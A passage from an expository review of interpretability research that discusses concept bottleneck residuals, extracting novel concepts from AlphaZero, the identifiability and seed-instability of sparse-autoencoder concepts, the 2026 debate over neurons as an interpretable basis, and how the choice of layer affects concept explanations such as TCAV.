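Here I(y; c) is the information that the concepts c carry about the label y, and the denominator is the information that the concepts and the input x together carry about y. In the task with three quantities, the input determines the label, so the denominator is one bit. The signs of two quantities determine the label half the time and otherwise leave both labels equally likely, so C is 0.5. Debot and Marra warn that this completeness score can be high even when a network relies on its residual.

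A similar caution applies to Espinosa Zarlenga's most interesting evidence. For each bird species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the head, for both the hybrid model and the leak-free one. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. Two leak-free models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid model trained without the extra term shared only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should then call the leak-free model interpretable and the hybrid one not.

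The overlap shows that the hybrid model uses the named concepts in much the same way. But 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and here they evidently often do. If the hybrid model without its residual were no more accurate than the leak-free model, its accuracy would fall from 73.3% to 47.6%, so removing the residual would change at least a quarter of its answers. A user who reads the five concepts as the reason for an answer would be misled in many of those cases.

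Designers can discourage reliance on the residual during training. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) switches the whole residual off at random, so that the head learns to predict without it where possible. The user can also switch it off later to get predictions from concepts alone. In Debot and Marra's comparison on photographs of faces, random switching reduced the reliance only up to the point where accuracy began to fall. Directly penalising the changes the residual makes to the prediction reduced the reliance further and made the networks more responsive to corrections.

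Removing the residual can make a network perform worse, even if the network has room for unnamed concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose activations are the sum of a part from known concepts, a part from unknown concepts and a residual. Without the residual, concepts account for all of the activations by construction, but the model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. Its score levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The developers kept the residual, partly because they did not know how this drop in performance would grow in larger models.

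### Extracting unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero

A residual lets the network use an unfamiliar property, but the user doesn't learn what the property is. Schut and colleagues tried to find such properties in AlphaZero and teach them to people. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. It combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

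The researchers wanted concepts that motivate a plan, so they compared the line of play that the search prefers with worse lines that it considered. If AlphaZero chose the better line because it increases some concept, the concept value should be higher along that line at every step. They therefore look for a vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every step t

where z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations at step t of the better and the worse line. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it favours vectors with few non-zero entries. (As written, the zero vector satisfies every constraint, so a useful solution also requires some minimum margin.) For plans that prevent something, the inequality points the other way. Each preferred line is compared with several worse ones that branch off at different moves, which narrows down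 the possible vectors.

Schut and colleagues first checked the method by applying a version of it to concepts that chess players already have. For strategic themes from a standard set of puzzles, the constraints held on 92% of new examples in one late layer. Moving the activations along a theme's vector also made the network better at solving puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses those concepts rather than merely representing them.

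They then searched for new concepts using only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and narrowed the results with two filters.

1. Teachability. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions typical of the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
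2. Novelty. They recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between strong human players, and found the main directions in each set. They kept a concept if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed its vector better than the same number of human ones, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

The novelty filter shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games, which could also be true of an idea that people already know but seldom use. The teachability filter keeps concepts that another version of the same network can learn from examples, and the ones it discards may include much of what makes AlphaZero hard to understand.

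### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters, all among the strongest players in the world, solved puzzles for three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and calculations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

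| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, and their total rose from 13 to 24 out of 52. But much of the gain came from the first grandmaster. The other three's total rose from 13 to 19 out of 40, which could easily be chance.

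In a puzzle for one of the concepts, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square from which a black pawn can chase it away. The grandmaster moved the bishop directly to the square it would retreat to. But the pawn's advance weakens the black king, which later lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Another grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a related puzzle afterwards.

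The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play without the selected concepts. The researchers did make this comparison for the student network, where training on one concept also improved play in random positions. The grandmasters may likewise have picked up AlphaZero's general style, or become better at guessing which surprising move the researchers had in mind. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may also have been easier. They also mention a bias in the other direction, since players sometimes wrote down AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

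The experiment is good evidence that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's selected positions, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts behind the vectors. The researchers also did not measure how much of AlphaZero's play the surviving concepts account for, so the method may help people understand a network without coming close to explaining it completely.

### New words for machine concepts

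If people can learn a network's concepts, they will need words for them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing new ones. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. A new word lets people refer to a machine's concept briefly and combine it with other words. It also guards against confirmation bias. Researchers once found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Calling its concept "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out yet.

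They think useful words must be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would rarely come up, and a word like "thing" is too vague to be informative. They think words for what happens in a network should likewise describe more than its outputs but less than its full arithmetic.

As a demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They learned the embeddings of these words from examples of preferred responses and left the rest of the model unchanged. Using one new word in an ordinary prompt controlled the length of the response, and using another produced more varied responses. Both words stand for human concepts that the researchers wanted to convey to the model. A third word, for responses that the model itself rates as good, comes closer to the problem of unfamiliar concepts. People can put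 this word in a prompt to see what kind of response the model produces, but they still have to work out what those responses have in common. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it.

They also answer several objections, including that the gap will close by itself because larger models have become much better at human tasks and seem to share more and more of our concepts. They reply that models will probably keep reacting to meaningless changes in their input that no person would notice, and that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap. The claim about superhuman systems needs more support. Schut and colleagues point out that a machine can outperform people through sheer computation, or by reasoning differently with knowledge that people already have, and neither requires an unfamiliar concept.

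Others would rather have an exhaustive map of a network's components and what each does. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that such mapping could keep up with the size of models. They note that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system, but that this has not given them an understanding of the worm.

The objection that existing words are enough is harder to dismiss. Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, but say that the description could be too long to use. That makes new words convenient, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title. The grandmasters' comments also support the objection, because they discussed AlphaZero's plans in terms of weak pawns, space and attacks on the king, all of which chess players already understood. How AlphaZero combined these ideas, and when it prioritized one over another,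 surprised them. If that is typical, some concepts that seem to be missing may be unfamiliar combinations of familiar ones, which an analyst could include in an explanation without giving up alignment.

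## Whether there is one correct set of concepts to extract

If AlphaZero's plans are combinations of familiar ideas, an analyst can list either the combinations or the ideas that go into them. The same choice arises in any layer, because one can combine concepts and take them apart again without losing information. If only one of the resulting sets is correct, there must be some criterion that distinguishes it from the others.

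Completeness doesn't. In the toy network, where f = 2·z1 + z2, the entangled pair u and v recovers the output as well as stripes and grass do, and it is only one of infinitely many such pairs. For any angle θ, let

u = cos θ · z1 + sin θ · z2 and v = sin θ · z1 − cos θ · z2

The output is then

f = (2 cos θ + sin θ) · u + (2 sin θ − cos θ) · v

Each of these pairs, together with the watermark, rebuilds the layer exactly, so the inequality that Kůr and colleagues proved implies that the completeness error is zero for all of them. Each also explains the output as a weighted sum. An angle of 0 gives stripes and grass (with the sign of grass reversed), and 45 degrees gives the entangled pair. At about 26.6 degrees, the weight of v is zero and f = √5 · u. This is the shortest explanation, but u is then just the output divided by √5.

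### What unlabelled data can settle

A discovery method that receives no labels can use only the distribution of the data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that this is not enough to identify the quantities that generated the data. Their theorem covers any two or more independent quantities that vary continuously. Infinitely many functions mix these quantities so that every new value depends on all the old ones, yet leave their joint distribution unchanged. For example, two independent quantities with the same normal distribution form a round cloud of points when plotted against each other, and the cloud looks the same after any rotation. For other distributions, one can convert each quantity to a normal one, rotate, and convert back. Pictures generated from the original quantities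 would have the same distribution as pictures generated from the mixed ones, so nobody could tell from the pictures alone which quantities were the real ones.

Any method that finds the right quantities must therefore rely on a further assumption. To test the assumptions in existing methods, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks to separate the factors behind simple pictures, such as shape, size and colour. They used six methods and seven datasets with known factors, and repeated each setting with 50 random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

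### Assumptions that make concepts identifiable

The theorem allows any function to mix the quantities. If the activations are a linear mixture of the true factors, as most concept methods assume, more is possible. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, worked out what a method needs in that case. They suppose that K components z generate each picture and that the layer's K activations are e = Dz for some invertible matrix D. A method that returns concept vectors as the rows of a matrix M identifies the components if it guarantees

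Me = PSz

for every input, where P changes the order of the components and S changes their scale. In other words, each concept value must be one true component times a constant.

They regard this as a minimal requirement, since there is little reason to trust a method that can't recover components known to exist. In their example, an image classifier mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern because most jack-o'-lanterns in its training data had dark backgrounds. An explanation that has darkness as a separate concept reveals the mistake, but one that mixes darkness with another concept could hide it.

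Four sets of assumptions are sufficient:

| Method | Assumption about the components | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | uncorrelated, with unequal variances | the layer encodes them at right angles |
| Independent component analysis | independent, at most one normally distributed | none |
| Disjoint mechanisms | none | each component affects different pixels |
| Independent mechanisms | none | the components' effects on the pixels are at right angles, and their relative sizes vary between pictures |

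The last two methods are new and use the derivatives of the concept values with respect to the pixels. They also require that the network not respond to changes to the picture that no component could produce. In pictures of zebras, the value for stripes should respond to pixels on the animal and the value for grass to pixels on the ground. An entangled value responds to both, so the disjoint-mechanisms method rejects it, even if stripes and grass are correlated.

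In the toy network, independent component analysis also finds the right pair, because stripes and grass are independent and take only two values each. Principal component analysis can't distinguish between the pairs. If stripes and grass had a correlation of 0.5, it would return the entangled pair, because u would have a variance of 1.5 and v a variance of 0.5. With enough data it would do so on every run, so a method can be perfectly reproducible and still return entangled concepts.

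Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on a small classifier trained on pictures of coloured shapes. The scores in the table run from 0 to 1 and measure whether each concept corresponds to exactly one true component and vice versa.

| Concepts | Components uncorrelated | Floor and background colour correlated | The same two strongly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
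| Disjoint mechanisms | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Independent mechanisms | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Single neurons | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Independent component analysis is clearly best when its assumption holds but loses its lead when the assumption fails. The disjoint-mechanisms method is steadier, but it falls far short of the perfect score it reached on artificial data designed to satisfy its assumptions. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that real pictures rarely satisfy those assumptions strictly. In a photograph, for example, an object's colour and shape affect many of the same pixels.

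The guarantees have two other limits. They cover all the components that generated the pictures, whether or not the network uses them, so a method that identifies everything in the toy layer also returns the watermark. They also assume that there are as many components as the layer has dimensions, so they don't apply to sparse autoencoders, which assume many more.

### Different seeds, different concepts

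Sparse autoencoders add the assumption that only a few concepts are active on any input. If that assumption determined a single set of concepts, and training reliably found it, two runs on the same activations should produce the same set. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 concepts each on a layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The runs used the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed. They then used an algorithm to pair every concept in one autoencoder with a concept in the other, maximizing the average similarity.

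An autoencoder has two vectors for each concept, one to compute its value and one to rebuild the activations from it. Paulo and Belrose counted a concept as shared if both its vectors matched the same concept in the other run, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two runs shared 42% of their concepts. On Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, runs with dictionaries of about 131,000 concepts shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's concepts appeared in none of the other eight.

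Many of the unshared concepts had clear meanings and were not just noise, although on average they were harder to describe than the shared ones. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words. An analyst with only the dictionary from the other run might never have learned that the first concept could be found.

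A correct set could still exist despite these results. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the objective's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, so training may stop at different imperfect answers. Longer training did increase the overlap. Alternatively, each dictionary might contain a random part of a much larger correct set. Larger dictionaries would then contain larger parts and should overlap more, but they overlapped less. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because larger dictionaries probably contain more rare concepts, which have few examples to learn from.

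Consistency across seeds also depends on the design of the autoencoder. The figures above come from autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest concept values for each input. An older design, which penalises the sum of the values, was more consistent. Earlier studies with smaller dictionaries also found that runs on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their concepts.

### Larger dictionaries split and combine concepts

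Disagreement between seeds would matter less if a large enough dictionary contained everything. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of concepts canonical if it is unique, complete (leaving nothing out) and atomic (no concept in it consists of simpler ones).

One experiment tested whether small dictionaries leave something out by inserting concepts from an autoencoder with 1,536 concepts into one with 768, both trained on the same layer of GPT-2. If the reconstruction improved, the concept carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, which was now counted twice. Of the 1,536 concepts, 657 were unlike any in the smaller dictionary, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", and inserting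 such concepts tended to improve the reconstruction. Across a series of eight dictionaries, the reconstruction error kept falling up to the largest, which had 98,304 concepts, so none of the smaller ones was complete.

The concepts in larger dictionaries are less atomic, however. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of shapes in three colours and three forms. A dictionary of six concepts can describe a blue square with two active concepts, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have a separate concept for each combination, so only one is active. A penalty on active concepts favours the larger dictionary, even if colour and form are independent and the network treats them separately. Favouring sparsity also selects the entangled pair in the toy network.

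To look for such combinations in a real dictionary, they trained a second autoencoder on the concept vectors of the first. It described each of the 49,152 vectors as a sum of about four vectors from a new dictionary of 2,304. The concept "Albert Einstein" broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right concept out of five options 73% of the time. The vectors in the new dictionary were similar to those of an ordinary autoencoder of about the same size.

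The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the original vectors, so "Einstein" may well contain something the parts miss. The decomposition also doesn't show that the network assembles Einstein from those parts, since two vectors can share a component because the network uses the things they stand for in similar ways. It does show that dictionary size determines whether an analyst will see one concept or several, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size to suit the task.

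Absorption, in which a general concept misses cases that a more specific one covers, has a similar cause. A dictionary could describe the word "lion" with two active concepts, "starts with L" and "lion". But if the vector for "lion" also includes the part for the initial L, "starts with L" can stay at zero and the reconstruction is just as good. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that larger and sparser dictionaries have more absorption. Absorption probably isn't the main reason that different seeds produce different concepts, because Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between seeds in sparser autoencoders, where absorption is worse.

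### Making the dictionary more stable

An ordinary sparse autoencoder can place its concept vectors anywhere in activation space, including places far from any real activations. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) restricts this freedom. Each concept vector d must be a weighted average of real activations a1, …, an:

d = w1 · a1 + … + wn · an, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

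When different runs build their dictionaries from averages of the same points, the dictionaries can differ less. Reconstruction is less accurate, however, because the best dictionary may contain vectors that cannot be formed by averaging those points. A relaxed version therefore adds a small correction of limited length to each vector, which recovers most of the lost accuracy while keeping much of the stability. On pictures of rabbits, this version produced separate concepts for ears, face, body and paws, which were more distinct than those of an unconstrained autoencoder.

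The constraint makes the answer more repeatable but does not make it correct. In the toy network, the average activations of all pictures with stripes are (1, 0, 0), the direction for stripes. The average for pictures with both stripes and grass is (1, 1, 0), the direction for u. Both vectors meet the constraint. If the data contained no stripes without grass, no average of real activations would point purely towards stripes, and the constraint would exclude the right vector. The constraint therefore makes concepts depend on which properties tend to occur together in the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without additional assumptions, no method based on reconstruction can reliably separate two properties that always occur together.

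### Neurons, directions, subspaces and regions

The rotation problem is worst for concepts defined as directions, since any rotated set of directions carries the same information.

Using a subspace as the concept avoids part of the problem. Every pair u and v in the toy network spans the same plane as stripes and grass, so an analyst who treats the plane as one concept needn't choose an angle. That concept is harder to name, and the analyst can no longer say whether stripes or grass mattered. For some properties this is no loss. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a sky that one could divide into left and right halves or upper and lower halves, with no reason to prefer either. A discussion on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, suggests that most current work could adapt to concepts with several dimensions, but that a failure of linearity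 would be a much more serious problem.

A region of activation space contains the same points whichever axes describe it, so analysts who treat regions as concepts do not have to choose axes. But they still have to choose where each region ends, because its boundary depends on the clustering method or probe that produced it.

Neurons are the only candidates whose axes are built into the network. Many layers pass each neuron's value separately through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. If the toy network applied this function to a picture with stripes and no grass, where z1 = 1 and z2 = −1, the result would be 1 and 0. In the rotated axes, the same picture has u = 0 and v = √2. The function leaves both unchanged, and converting them back gives 1 and −1. Rotating the axes before this step would therefore change what the network computes. But where a network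 only forms weighted sums, rotating the activations changes no output if the next weights are adjusted to match.

The arithmetic of some layers singles out a set of units, but for several years most researchers thought those units usually didn't correspond to anything recognisable. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also respond to several concepts without superposition, if the concepts' directions are exactly at right angles but don't line up with the neurons, as in the toy network after a rotation.

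### The case for neurons in late 2026

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition, which he had helped to find. He said the late layers of InceptionV1 looked incoherent because of flaws in its architecture and in the tools used to study it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with network size and training data unchanged, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. The neuron for cats and cars seems to respond to a V shape that both have.

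For language models, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative values separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many of a neuron's apparently unrelated responses come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation, in which it gradually comes to respond to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

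The essay acknowledges how much the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the analyst includes. The history of the "iy" neuron explains why it responds to such different texts, but someone who doesn't know that history would still need two descriptions to predict its behaviour. Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the figure look better, because a neuron that stands for one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two clean units. If every unclear pole belonged to a different neuron, a fifth of neurons would have at least one.

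Goodfire followed the essay with measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model sends each piece of text through a few of its many specialised blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neurons to zero raised prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and described each one. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, some neurons had several unrelated roles.

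In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested the sparsity result on 23 open models by measuring how many neurons each needs to stay within the same 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A model can therefore use a small share of its neurons and still use far more than anyone could read. This doesn't make neurons worse than the alternatives, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found them to be as sparse a basis as the concepts of sparse autoencoders.

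In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. In the language models they studied, each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that later layers use. They interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a linear map based on averaged derivatives that reads out the concepts represented at intermediate layers. Shone and Dunlap then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

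A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In one example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both in a text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated functions or one, depending on whether it is judged by its inputs or its output.

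This helps explain how researchers could look at similar neurons and reach opposite conclusions. It also limits what the result means for explanations, because most of the methods here treat a concept as a property of the input, and "adds the word John" describes an output. Saying that the model said "John" because a John neuron was active is nearly as empty as explaining a class by its own score. Explaining why the neuron was active would still require distinguishing the two kinds of text that activate it.

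Other researchers doubt the larger claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* quoted Chris Potts of Stanford University as saying that Cammarata's essay amounts to little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. Hilton could be right even if most neurons are readable, since someone can know what each part does without knowing how millions of them produce an answer.

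### One set, or several for different purposes

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the concepts the network uses. Leask and colleagues reach a similar view but leave open whether canonical units exist. Cammarata thinks they do, and that researchers have been studying approximations of them. Each side has better evidence against the other's method than for its own general claim. Different autoencoders find different sets of concepts, which shows that the method doesn't reliably find one set, but the network may still have one. The network's own units are worth studying because some neurons are readable, though other sets of units may be just as readable.

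The practical results favour choosing concepts to suit the purpose. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Someone without labels may therefore do well with neurons, but someone with labels and a single property to detect has little reason to insist on them. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its long-term aim of breaking networks down completely, and now gives more weight to near-term safety work and to describing models at several levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

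Even if we accept several sets of concepts, some can be better than others for a particular purpose. In the toy network, {z1, z2} and {u, v} give the same output for every picture. But adding grass to a picture changes one value in the first set and both values in the second, so the first is better for predicting the effect of an edit. Someone who only wants to compress the activations may prefer the second, because one of its values is always zero.

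Some claims about the network also hold whichever set of concepts the analyst uses. For example, a watermark doesn't affect the output however one divides the plane of stripes and grass. But the claim that the network relies on exactly two concepts depends on the division, since one concept is enough at 26.6 degrees. For a sparse autoencoder, an analyst can partly check this by retraining with other seeds. A concept that recurs may still be entangled, but one that appears in only one of nine runs is a poor basis for claims about what the network represents.

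## Which layer to extract concepts from

A concept that recurs across seeds at one layer may be absent from the next layer or have a different effect there. Every method described so far starts by splitting the network at a chosen layer, and changing that layer can reverse the explanation even when the network, concept and pictures stay the same.

### What changes with depth

In an image classifier built from convolutions, a unit in the first layer typically responds to a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. A unit in the second layer combines nine neighbouring units of the first, so it covers 5 by 5 pixels, and the patches grow with each layer. A unit that covers 25 pixels can detect orange or an edge but not a wheel. Transformers, the design behind current language models, don't have this limit, because the activations for one word can draw on other words from the first layer onwards. Their early layers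 are limited instead by how little processing has taken place.

Concepts also become more abstract in deeper layers. Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures that strongly activate the vector for "car" in successive layers of a ResNet-50. The pictures for earlier layers consist of box-like shapes with nothing recognisable as a car, while those for later layers show whole sections of cars, even though the vectors all have the same name. *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) looked for a similar pattern in language models by training a classifier on every layer of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. It ranked tasks by complexity, from facts to emotions to inference, and concluded that models typically acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers.

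The remaining computation gets simpler at later layers. After the last layer of most image classifiers, only a weighted sum is left, so an explanation that starts there has little else to account for. Fel and colleagues also point out that TCAV scores are less reliable for early layers, because derivatives become noisier further from the output.

For these reasons, most analysts start at the end of the network and work backward, as Yeh and colleagues do. Nicolson and colleagues also use late layers. They argue that activations near the output contain less information irrelevant to the prediction and can represent more complex concepts. Testing every layer of a ResNet-50 would also have required too much computation for them.

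### Why probe accuracy cannot locate a concept

A less arbitrary method would be to train a probe at every layer and choose the layer where it does best. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trains probes this way in language models and adds a control that randomises the activations. If accuracy then drops sharply, the probe was using information from the network rather than just learning the task itself.

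That control can confirm that a layer contains the information, but so does every earlier layer. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so it can't contain anything about the input that the earlier layer lacked. The richest source of information about stripes is the picture itself. (In a transformer this is true of the activations for all words taken together. Those for a single word can gain information from the others.)

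A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can read a concept from a layer. Suppose one layer holds two coin flips and the next holds only their XOR. A linear probe for the XOR can reach at most 75% accuracy on the first layer but 100% on the second, although the second contains less information. A probe with a hidden layer could reach 100% on both. Accuracy can also fall with depth, as it did for dark corners and dark borders in the skin cancer network that Nicolson and colleagues studied, probably because the later layers of that network keep less information about position.

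Probe accuracy often hardly differs between layers. In a network trained on artificial pictures, Nicolson and colleagues' probes for shapes were over 93% accurate in every layer analysed. In a ResNet-50, their probes for stripes were over 96% accurate in every layer tested. Accuracy is still useful for ruling layers out. Nicolson and colleagues required at least 90% in most of their experiments, but layers that met this threshold still gave contradictory results.

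### Layer consistency

To say exactly what agreement between two layers would mean, let a(x) be the activations at the earlier layer and b(x) those at the later one, and let h be the part of the network in between, so that b(x) = h(a(x)). Nicolson and colleagues call the concept vectors v_a and v_b consistent if, for every input x,

h(a(x) + v_a) = b(x) + v_b

Adding stripes at the earlier layer and letting the network continue must give the same result as adding them directly at the later layer. The network's output is then the same in both cases.

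They prove that this is possible only if h is the sum of a linear map, a constant and a function with period v_a. If the vectors are consistent, a step of v_a changes h by v_b. The same step also changes any linear map that sends v_a to v_b by v_b, so the difference between h and that map stays the same and therefore has period v_a.

Common network components break this condition. Suppose the toy network's layer is followed by one that replaces negative numbers with 0. In a picture with stripes, adding 1 to z1 takes it from 1 to 2 and raises the next layer's value by 1. In a picture without stripes, the same step takes z1 from −1 to 0 and leaves the next layer's value at 0, so no single vector in the next layer matches both changes.

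Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that a real network meets the condition. But the condition is a little looser than it sounds, because a function that is constant along v_a also counts as repeating. The layers in between can be arbitrarily nonlinear in other directions, as long as a step along v_a always has the same effect.

The researchers measured how far real vectors are from consistent by taking steps of about 1% of the typical length of the activations and computing the distance between the two sides of the equation. For stripes in ResNet-50, ordinary concept vectors were more consistent than vectors learned from random pictures, but the error was not zero. Searching for the best possible vector in the later layer reduced the error but did not eliminate it. No vector in that layer would have matched, so the problem isn't that the probe found the wrong one.

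In TCAV, by the chain rule, the derivative of the output along v_a at the earlier layer equals its derivative along J(x)·v_a at the later layer, where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of h at input x. The direction J(x)·v_a changes from image to image, while v_b stays the same. Accurate probes at the two layers can therefore give opposite scores even when both scores are calculated correctly.

Nicolson and colleagues found several such cases. In a network trained on artificial pictures, results from one layer suggested that crosses count in favour of the class "solid red squares", while results from the next layer suggested that they count against it. In ResNet-50, stripes favoured "tiger" and "leopard" in the second-to-last convolutional block, but earlier blocks showed no sensitivity to stripes. In the skin cancer network, results from the fifth block from the end suggested that a ruler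 in the photograph made a malignant classification more likely, while results from the last block suggested that it made one less likely. The two probes differed in accuracy by less than 1%.

To find out how common this is, they computed a consistency score for each pair of a concept and a class,

consistency = |2p − 1|

where p is the share of layers whose TCAV score is higher than that of random vectors. It is 1 if all layers agree on the direction and 0 if they split evenly.

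| | Artificial pictures | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Pairs scoring 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs scoring 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

A mean of 0.868 corresponds to 93% of layers agreeing on the direction. If a coin flip determined the direction at each of eight layers, the mean would be 0.27. So one layer usually gives the same direction as the rest. But a score of 0.5 or less means that at least a quarter of the layers give the opposite direction to the majority, and an analyst who tests only one layer can't tell which pairs are affected. The measure also covers only statistically significant scores, so it misses cases like the tiger's stripes, where one layer shows an effect and the others show none.

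The researchers suspect that vectors in different layers represent different components of a concept, as the boxes and car sections suggest. They recommend computing scores at several layers. Agreement across layers is some reassurance, but it doesn't show that the concept's name is right, as the clinical concepts in the skin cancer network showed.

### Choosing a layer for each concept

If different layers hold different versions of a concept, the right layer may depend on the concept. One option is CRAFT's recursive procedure, which splits a puzzling concept into sub-concepts at an earlier layer. The analyst can repeat the split at a still earlier layer for any sub-concept that remains unclear. Fel and colleagues explain that concepts blend near the output because training draws the examples of each class together, so that a final weighted sum can separate them from other classes.

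Fel and colleagues point out that ordinary discovery methods already take one such step. These methods collect pictures that the network puts in the same class at its output, then look for concepts at an earlier layer.

The recursion gives the analyst a reason to move to an earlier layer, which the usual rule of thumb does not. The analyst still has to decide which concepts are unclear and how far back to go. The intruder tests gave only weak evidence that the recursion helps. Because the procedure keeps only the strongest tenth of the crops, it may miss whatever causes the concept's weaker responses.

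A sub-concept also needs its own measure of importance, because a vector at an earlier layer need not have the same effect as its parent. CRAFT avoids the noisy derivatives by using Sobol indices. It multiplies each concept value by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and passes them to the head. The importance of concept i is

importance = E[ Var(output | all multipliers except the i-th) ] / Var(output)

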